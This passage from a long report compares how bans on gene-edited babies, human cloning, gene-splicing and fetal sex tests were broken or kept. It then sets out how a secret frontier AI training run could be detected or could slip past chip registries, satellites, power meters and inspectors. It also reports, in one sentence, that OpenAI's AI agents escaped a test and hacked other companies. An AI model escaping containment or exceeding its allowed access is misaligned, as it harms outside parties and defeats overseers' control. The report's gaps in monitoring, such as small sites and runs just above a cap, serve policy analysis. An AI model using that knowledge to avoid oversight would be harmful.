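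The journalist Antonio Regalado found an entry for the experiment in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story on 25 November 2018, about 20 months after He Jiankui began recruiting couples. He Jiankui released videos about the twins the same day. He had entered the trial in the register himself, hired a publicist and given reporters access to his laboratory, so the world would soon have heard of the twins anyway.

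He Jiankui's exposure is poor evidence that others would be caught. The court said that he and his two co-defendants had acted for fame and wealth, and they could not become famous without making the experiment public. A clinic that sold edited embryos to private clients would have no reason to register a trial. The parents would probably keep quiet, and the child would look like any other.

He Jiankui pleaded guilty, and in December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan ($430,000), according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). MIT Technology Review reports that he was also banned from reproductive medicine for life. One colleague went to prison for two years, and another received a suspended sentence. The trial was closed to the public, according to *Chinese Scientist Who Genetically Edited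 Babies Gets 3 Years in Prison* (Wee, 2019). The charge was "illegal medical practices" because China had no specific law against making a gene-edited baby. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has been a specific crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

### Companies that want the rules changed

About 70 countries now have laws against editing embryos for reproduction, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Others have vague rules or none. South Africa issued research guidelines in 2024 that seemed to allow it, and lawyers disagreed about whether the country's health law did. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try such editing. Congress has to renew this provision regularly, so a company could end the ban by persuading enough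 legislators to let it lapse.

American start-ups are preparing for that possibility. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three that in 2025 were interested in editing embryos for pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. She says in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to collect enough safety data to convince Congress. Origin works on donated embryos in the laboratory, which is legal. Like Innospec, these companies would gain from a change in the rules, but none is known to have bribed anyone or broken a ban.

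The technical obstacles are getting smaller. The version of CRISPR that He Jiankui used cuts both strands of the DNA, which can destroy a whole chromosome in an embryo. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt reports that two new studies used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision, although serious problems remain. The biologist Amander Clark, who was not involved, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing was a "non-starter".

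In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for reproduction. Many of their members treat patients who are already ill, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told NPR he was afraid that start-ups would make a mistake and set back the field. Legitimate researchers therefore have a reason to report a rogue colleague, but the scientists who knew about He Jiankui had the same reason and kept quiet.

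Couples with an inherited disease usually have an alternative to gene editing, because a clinic can test their embryos and implant one without the mutation. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so there is only a 6% chance that four embryos all carry it. But some couples get very few embryos. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin and wanted to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. After several rounds of treatment they had one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

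Testing embryos can't produce a trait that none of them has, so parents who want smarter or stronger children would gain more from editing. Tie says she has no interest in editing for such traits, but the gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov doubts that the companies are honest about their aims. The bioethicist Alta Charo expects "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open in countries with looser rules. A patient could return home pregnant, and her own country would have almost no way to find out that the embryo had been edited.

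### Why there are no known human clones

To clone an animal, scientists take the nucleus from an adult's cell, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, and implant the resulting embryo. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments banned using this method to make babies. Britain and Japan passed laws specifically against it, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though some states ban it.

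Some people said they were cloning humans anyway. In April 2002 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori claimed that a patient was pregnant with a clone. On 27 December Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A DNA test could easily have confirmed this, since a clone has the same DNA as the person who supplied the cell. Clonaid first agreed to a test and then refused, and nobody has confirmed its claim or any other claim of human cloning.

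Technical difficulty probably held back human cloning at the time more than obedience did, because Antinori and Clonaid were openly defying the consensus against it. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used more than 2,000 human eggs and claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had faked the results. Scientists first obtained such cells in 2013, and they did not try to produce a baby.

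Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Using cells from a monkey fetus, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females and got two healthy babies. Most people who wanted a clone would have to use cells from an adult. When the scientists tried this, they implanted 181 embryos in 42 females, and the only two babies born alive soon died. Even at the better rate, someone who wanted one human clone would need about ten surrogate mothers, many of whom would miscarry. Each surrogate would be a possible witness, and few doctors would take the risk.

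Demand also seems weak. An infertile couple can use donated sperm or eggs, which is cheaper and far safer than cloning and avoids its stigma. Some owners pay companies around $50,000 to clone a dead dog, so a small market for cloned children might exist if the method worked. The bans have probably helped to keep reputable clinics and investors away. But the lack of confirmed clones is weak evidence of how many people would obey a ban on something that was easy to do and badly wanted.

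### The pause in gene-splicing, 1974–75

Scientists have also stopped work without a law requiring it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

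The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Berg later wrote that everyone had kept to the pause. He could not have known this for certain, and as an organiser he had an interest in its success, but no violation has come to light in 50 years.

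Complying with the pause was unusually easy. Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, the leading researchers knew one another, and several had signed the letter. Most depended on government grants. A scientist who broke the pause could not have published the result, and publication was the main reward for the work. Everyone also expected to resume the work soon, so waiting meant losing months rather than a career.

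Commercial competition soon made the rules harder to keep. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the US National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe. They said they destroyed the material when they learned of the mistake, but the public heard about the breach only months later, from the journal *Science*. The breach was minor and doesn't prove that anyone cheated during the pause, but it suggests that researchers might have been more likely to break the pause if it had lasted until a valuable product was within reach.

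### India's ban on revealing the sex of a fetus

Many Indian families prefer sons, who traditionally inherit property and support their parents, while a daughter's family may have to pay a dowry. When ultrasound scanners spread in the 1980s, parents could learn the sex of a fetus and abort a girl. A law passed in 1994 and in force from 1996 banned testing to learn a fetus's sex and barred doctors from revealing it. An amendment in force since February 2003 named ultrasound more explicitly and extended the ban to methods of selecting sex before conception, according to Rajya Sabha (2007), a record of India's upper house of parliament.

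In India, clinics have to register their scanners and complete a Form F for each pregnant woman they scan. Clinics can lose their registration for a violation, and offenders can go to prison for up to five years, according to The Indian Express' *Falling child sex ratio, systemic bias*.

Doctors can evade this system with an ordinary scanner because the same picture that reveals a heart defect may also show the sex of the fetus. They can tell the parents with a nod or a word, nobody present has a reason to complain, and the Form F can still be filled in correctly. Inspectors therefore tend to find mistakes in paperwork. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2026, officials had charged a doctor in Maharashtra after finding seven forms without the patient's signature and nine without the doctor's. He said that his staff had been busy. The court let the prosecution continue, although missing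 signatures do not show that he revealed the sex of any fetus.

Cheap portable scanners have also let operators move illegal sex tests out of registered clinics. Maharashtra inspected nearly all of its 11,837 registered centres, but The Indian Express' *Maharashtra sex determination racket goes underground* reports that operators now scan women in private homes, much as Iraq and Iran did their secret work at undeclared sites. The state sends pregnant women as decoys to catch them, but only 13 of 118 decoy operations succeeded in 2025–26. It also pays informers 100,000 rupees for a tip that leads to successful action, as The Indian Express' *Maharashtra registers 627 illegal sex determination cases till March 2026* reports.

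### Counting breaches that nobody saw

Birth statistics reveal sex selection that inspectors miss. *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing* gives the usual ratio in most populations as about 105 boys born for every 100 girls, or 952 girls per 1,000 boys. If far fewer girls are born in a large population, some parents must be selecting boys, even if no one can identify them.

India's census found 945 girls per 1,000 boys among children up to the age of six in 1991, 927 in 2001 and 919 in 2011. These figures reflect both selective abortion and the deaths of neglected girls, so the ratio at birth is a better test of the ban, as *Sex Ratio at Birth in India, Its Relation to Birth Order* points out. A large government sample survey found 918 girls per 1,000 boys at birth in 2022–24, one more than in 2021–23, according to Hindustan Times' *Deaths in India remain above pre-Covid rate, fertility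 rate below replacement*. Outlook India's *India Registered Over 2.5 Crore Births In 2024* (2026) reports 933 for 2024 from the national birth register.

India registers about 25 million births a year. At a ratio of 918 girls per 1,000 boys, about 13 million of them are boys and 12 million are girls. At the normal ratio, there would be about 12.4 million girls for that many boys, so about 400,000 girls are missing each year.

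| Measure | Girls per 1,000 boys | Girls missing per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sample survey, 2022–24 | 918 | about 450,000 |
| Birth register, 2024 | 933 | about 250,000 |

Both estimates assume a natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls, and would fall by about 120,000 if it were 106. The pattern within families is stronger evidence of sex selection. Jha and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 that among second children whose older sibling was a girl, the ratio fell from 906 girls per 1,000 boys in 1990 to 836 in 2005. They found no such drop when the first child was a boy. A biological cause is unlikely to depend on the sex of an older sibling, but parents who already have a daughter have more reason to select a son.

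The same study estimated that Indian parents aborted 4.2 to 12.1 million girls from 1980 to 2010. A question in *PNDT Act* (2017), from the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, gives only the top of that range, 12 million. In Maharashtra alone, a state document puts the loss at more than 406,000 girls in the decade before the 2011 census.

However, birth statistics can show that a region has a problem, but rarely which doctor is responsible. Air samples had the same limitation with CFC-11. In a hospital with 500 births a year, a ratio of 918 girls per 1,000 boys means about five missing girls, while chance typically moves the number of girls by about 11 in either direction. A shortage of this size becomes twice as large as the usual chance variation only after roughly 12,000 births.

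It also depends on the government publishing the numbers. India's latest national family health survey, released in May 2026, left out the sex ratio at birth (Mathur 2026, *Anaemia, IMR, MMR, clean fuel use*). Ministry sources said other official reports already covered it, according to The Indian Express' *Key health and population indicators, anaemia data*. Those reports do include the national figure, but researchers have lost an independent check on it from a survey that covered 715 districts.

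### Few convictions and a slow improvement

Total convictions under the law rose from 271 in 2015 to 713 in 2023, or about 55 new ones a year, according to ThePrint. Sources disagree on the total number of cases. ThePrint gives 3,563 by 2023, but a ministerial reply (Rajya Sabha, 2020) had already given 4,641 by March 2020. Only 184 cases in 2023–25 were for revealing the sex of a fetus, the act at the centre of the ban, according to *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases* (Kshatriya, The New Indian Express, 2026).

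Maharashtra's courts had decided 462 cases by February 2025, and 127 of them (27%) ended in conviction. *Maharashtra Files 625 PCPNDT Cases Since 2001, Secures 127 Convictions* (Srivastava) counts these convictions from 2001, which works out to about five a year. The Indian Express dates all 127 to 2024–26, but this is much less likely, because its own figures show that the state had already reached that number by February 2025.

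India convicts one person for every 4,500 to 8,000 girls missing at birth. At that rate, a doctor whose tests lead to 50 abortions a year would have about a 1% chance or less of being convicted each year. By the calculation used for secret breaches, the penalty would then have to be about 99 times the doctor's yearly gain to deter him. Doctors also risk losing their scanners. Officials had sealed or seized 3,521 by 2023, according to Business Standard.

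The ratio has nevertheless improved, from 896 girls per 1,000 boys in 2015–17 to 918 in 2022–24. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2025) credits better enforcement. *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court also called for strict enforcement in June 2026, but treated the improvement as only partial. Enforcement may not explain all of the improvement, because over the same years India ran a national campaign to value daughters and more girls went to school. Comparisons between states suggest that attitudes matter more than the law. According to NDTV's *Maharashtra Sex Ratio At Birth Raises Alarm Over Urban-Rural Divide*, the ratio is 974 in Kerala and 876 in Delhi, although the same ban applies in both. In Maharashtra, it rose by 22 points in the countryside over about a decade and fell by 23 in the cities, so the statewide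 ratio hardly changed.

Studies of the law's early years disagree. *Missing Girls in India* examined births at one hospital over 11 decades and concluded that the law had little impact. It found a ratio of 855 girls per 1,000 boys in the decade before the ban took effect and 865 in 2005. But the margin of error for 2005 ran from 814 to 918, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013) compared states that the new law affected with Maharashtra, which had passed its own ban in 1988. They estimated that without the national law, the ratio among young children would have fallen by another 13 to 20 points between 1991 and 2001. Their comparison depends heavily on one state, but it is a better test than checking whether the ratio rose, because a ban can help even while the problem gets worse. The law has probably prevented some abortions of girls, though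 far fewer than lawmakers hoped.

### When thousands of people can break a ban

The more people who can break a ban, the more likely it is that someone will, even if each of them is very likely to obey. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it in any year. With 50 capable laboratories, roughly the situation in 1974, the chance of at least one breach that year is 5%. With 5,000 it is 99%, and with 50,000 the government should expect about 50 breaches a year. India had registered 25,770 clinics and other units by February 2005, according to the Parliament of India, and its doctors face much more temptation than this example assumes.

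Cheap equipment lets more people break a ban and makes punishment less effective. A portable ultrasound scanner costs a few thousand dollars, so an operator whose scanner is confiscated can soon buy another. India requires manufacturers and distributors to register, but scanners have many legitimate uses, and stopping sales would harm the care of pregnant women. Tabaie (2017), in *Stopping female feticide in India*, considers the restrictions on ultrasound a failure. Blood tests that detect fetal DNA could weaken the restrictions further, since a family could send a sample abroad and wouldn't need a scanner.

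Embryo editing is still easier to control. The chemicals are cheap, but the work requires a fertility laboratory, skilled staff and a doctor to implant the embryo. He Jiankui had to deceive the doctors, and he would have had trouble using a clinic that checked where each embryo came from. If editing becomes reliable enough for any fertility clinic to offer, there will be far more clinics to watch.

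A ban that thousands of people can break may still be worth having if each breach does limited harm. India's ban on prenatal sex tests, for example, is worth having if it prevents even a tenth of the abortions it targets. Such a ban is much less useful if one violator could cause a disaster. Small-scale AI training on common hardware would be similarly hard to police, so a ban on AI training is more practical if the dangerous runs need equipment that few people own.

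## How a secret frontier training run could be detected

Far fewer organisations could secretly carry out a frontier training run than could offer an illegal ultrasound scan, because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. Outsiders can look for the chips, the buildings that house them, the electricity they use and the people who work with them. The difficulty of the search depends mainly on where a ban sets its limit, because a low limit also covers runs that need only a few hundred chips.

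### Measuring a training run

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and training adjusts them through repeated arithmetic until the model performs well. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. For any training run,

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds.

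Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages 40% of its top speed, it performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100 chips. Epoch knew of no larger run at the time, but the compute used to train frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year, so newer models may well have used more.

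### Compute caps and the 16-chip rule

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop such runs. They believe that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would set three compute limits and forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, a fast connection or a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

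| Training run | Proposed rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach this size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Forbidden | 6 months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | 5 years |

The times assume that chips run at 40% of their top speed, so 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year (16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip rule to make illegally large runs "infeasibly slow" on unmonitored hardware. That is true of the main cap, but the owner of a permitted cluster could pass the lowest limit in under three weeks. Many developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the H100's top speed, to 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The treaty would count every operation, so training with 8-bit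 numbers would halve the times.

The main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low compared with the compute used for existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, including one with a higher cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and two with caps of 10²⁷. A lower cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to police, because exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take only about 290 H100-equivalents, whereas exceeding 10²⁷ would take about 290,000.

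### Accounting for every chip

Inspectors could start at the factories, because few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Inspectors could therefore compare the manufacturers' records with the chips that governments declare, to find any that were not declared.

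As with plutonium, a small percentage gap can be large enough for a violation. Suppose 10 million H100-equivalents exist and 1% of them are unaccounted for. Those 100,000 chips, at 40% utilization for 100 days, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two-thirds of the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

The real stock is larger. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch figure of 20.2 million, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Manufacturers sold about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales followed that trend, manufacturers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026.

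| Stock of H100-equivalents | 1% of the stock | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (assumed) | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 times |
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 202,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times |
| 42 million (September 2026, extrapolated) | 420,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 times |

A 1% gap would hide a roughly frontier-sized run in any of these years. A run just over MIRI's cap would be far harder to catch, since 290 chips are less than one in 100,000 of today's stock.

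Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them instead of estimating how much plutonium dust is stuck in a plant's pipes. A registry that tracked each new chip from the factory to its data centre could in principle be exact. The main difficulty is the millions of chips that companies sold before any registry existed.

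Public records on those chips are patchy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to "other" owners, many of them ordinary smaller businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest but might fail to find about a million. A million H100-equivalents in a single cluster could match Grok 4 in about 15 days.

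Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China in violation of American export rules. Epoch's work on chip smuggling draws mainly on indictments and journalism, which cover only cases that somebody exposed. Companies also sell chips weeks or months before they are installed. If the trend held, they sold about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. With a one-month delay, 3 million would be in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at any time, about 7% of the stock.

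A supply chain with few companies does not guarantee honest records, either. The United States had strong reason to watch TSMC's sales to Chinese firms. But according to *The H20 Problem*, by IFP, an American think tank that favours export controls, TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for those firms, sometimes in violation of US rules.

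Chip manufacturers already keep the sales records needed for a registry of chip locations, but no international body collects them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a registry. One of the seven, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also covers tracking chip production and inspecting chip factories.

### Finding the buildings

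Chips that are missing from the records still need a building, electricity and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that such a site would normally need cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling stands out in a satellite image. Smaller sites are much harder to recognise.

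| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of MIRI's main cap | Cooling visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 340 | Very large plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 | Towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 | Similar to a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.4 × 10²³ | 0.3 | Nothing distinctive |

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin and comes largely from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. A method that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods. If the limit is about right, satellites could miss a site that could exceed MIRI's cap 30-fold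 in 100 days, but would have a good chance of finding one that could exceed a cap of 10²⁷.

Analysts can learn a lot about a large site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch based these estimates partly on satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment. In an image from August 2026, it saw coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and concluded that the building was in operation.

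But the data centres identified in Epoch's survey held only 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government that searched everywhere would find more. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns readers to treat such data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because little information is available.

Electricity records offer a second way to search. Most businesses use less power at night, whereas a data centre uses almost the same amount around the clock. So do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. If investigators checked only sites that use more than 10 megawatts, they would have a list of perhaps a few thousand places, but with a threshold of 0.1 megawatts the list would include millions of ordinary businesses.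 Power companies have these records, but a foreign government can't read them without the companies' cooperation.

Governments and private companies already operate satellites, which can observe data centres without the permission needed to get power records. The largest data centres have also become easier to see, since the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Spreading training over many smaller sites would make any method that relies on finding one large building less effective.

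### Checking what declared chips do

A satellite image can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass MIRI's main cap on training compute in about seven hours, and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months. Inspectors who visited twice a year, as they did in Iraq before 1991, would have little chance of seeing the seven-hour run. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant technology can take over some of the monitoring.

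*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND, describes six "layers" of verification designed for operations that use thousands of chips for months. They believe that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

| Layer | What it would reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
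|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs each chip ran | Both sides must trust the chip's supplier, and old chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but not yet secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that chips send each other | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work explains all the computing done | Researchers have not solved the analysis | Needs development and testing |
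| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Secret plans, messages and sites | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Agencies already exist |

The taps and sensors would be used together. A company would declare every job its chips have run. The tap would record the data passing between chips, and a small computer guarded by both governments would rerun some of the declared jobs to check whether the results match the recorded data. Suppose a forbidden run takes up 1% of a site's chip-hours, and inspectors test 200 chip-hours at random. If every hour from the forbidden run fails to match, they have an 87% chance of catching it. The company must not be able to predict which hours inspectors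 will test, or it could prepare for the tests, as Volkswagen did for laboratory tests.

Power meters would then indicate whether the company left any jobs out. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% use performs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the declared jobs account for 97% of that, the remaining 3% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times MIRI's main cap. To rule out a run just above the cap, the measurements would have to be accurate to about 0.6%. The site could not exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, even at 100% use.

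Engineers are working on some of the missing tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. The paper does not address how to find undeclared chips.

A trial in August 2026 showed that an outsider can test an AI model without either side revealing its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an outside institute, AVERI, evaluated Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Google and AVERI both approved the program in advance. The model and the questions then went in encrypted form into an enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's computers that kept the questions and the model's weights confidential. This comes close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal inspection. But Google took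 part willingly, and the trial measured the behaviour of one finished model. Verifying a treaty would also require establishing what all the other chips were doing, at sites whose owners might want to cheat.

### Inspectors with access to everything

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argue that governments do not need to wait for such devices. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so Choussat and Khoja think giving inspectors access would be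 simple. AI systems could search the records for anything suspicious.

Inspectors with this much access could also enforce rules that power meters can't check, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research by themselves. They would have a good chance of noticing a frontier-sized run, which needs many staff and a large share of the company's chips. A run just above MIRI's cap would be much easier to overlook. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and such a run would occupy fewer than one in 5,000 of them for 100 days. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute, but this approach would not find a run that small.

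The two governments may be unwilling to show each other so much. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already keep their secrets badly. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign states can recruit insiders or break into computers. This only partly answers the objection, because a spy has to steal one document at a time and may be caught, while an inspector could read everything legally. They also draw a comparison with nuclear inspections, but an inspector who counts warheads learns little about how to build one, while an inspector who reads a company's code may learn how to build its models. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan. Armed forces that use the same models would have further secrets to protect.

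The inspectors would also depend partly on the company's own records, as the whaling commission depended on Soviet catch reports. Physical access to the chips makes false records riskier, and rival governments have a better reason to report each other than Japan had to report the Soviet Union, which supplied it with whale meat. But a company could do forbidden work at another site. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use to find hidden projects, so their plan has the same difficulty with small sites as every other plan.

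Devices that protect secrets would make access easier to accept, but nobody has shown that they can withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could circumvent both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. They add that verification could concentrate information and power, especially if the equipment that checks a chip can also switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve switching off a chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification tools could be misused and that publishing research on them could help evaders.

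Whole-lab inspection is therefore the better method for a ban that has to start soon, if both governments accept it. The history of arms control gives little reason to expect that they would. Human inspectors could begin the work and hand parts of it to devices as the technology improves. Choussat and Khoja expect that a slowdown would give governments time to develop these devices.

### Intelligence and insiders

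Intelligence agencies may still find an undeclared site that is too small for satellites to recognise. They can intercept messages, recruit agents and follow purchases without the other government's consent. Exiles and spies provided the first leads in Iran. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for agencies to watch. But other countries may have to take the resulting accusations on trust, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

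A challenge inspection could test an accusation. Under the MIRI draft, each inspection would need approval by consensus from an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. This appears to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, three-quarters of its executive council must vote to stop an inspection.

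Insiders could reveal what a building is for, as Pasechnik did for Biopreparat, but a secret training project would have far fewer insiders than Biopreparat had. If 500 people knew about a project that lasted a year, Grimes's formula gives a 0.2% chance of a leak at his lowest rate of disclosure and 11% at his highest. If rewards and protection raised each person's yearly chance of speaking to one in 400, the chance of a leak would be about 51%.

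Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but one that worked in a democracy might achieve little in a state that imprisons people for revealing its secrets. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment kept quiet even though they faced much less of a threat. An AI treaty could give insiders a confidential channel to foreign inspectors and a safe place to live. Insiders would also need evidence, such as a computing log showing the site and the number of chips, so that inspectors would know where to look and what to count.

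## Rules, incentives and penalties for a ban on frontier training

As of the end of 2026, no treaty forbids frontier training runs, and neither the United States nor China has outlawed them. If governments agree on a ban, they will have to keep its limits up to date, stop forbidden runs before they finish, and ensure that cheaters lose more than they gain.

### What governments and companies have promised

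On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory safety tests before companies release advanced AI models. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to Hindustan Times, the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, which is not binding. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Reuters reported, but neither promised to limit training.

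On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page accord on internal controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of security agreements between the US government and companies, notes that the signatories only "believe each company should" adopt the controls. They firmly commit only to meeting regularly to set standards.

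Companies have also paused training on their own. OpenAI did so after its AI agents escaped a test in July and hacked other companies, but it had resumed by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Press Trust of India reported another pause later that month. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown and committed his company to admitting independent monitors, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Each company can reverse its own decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

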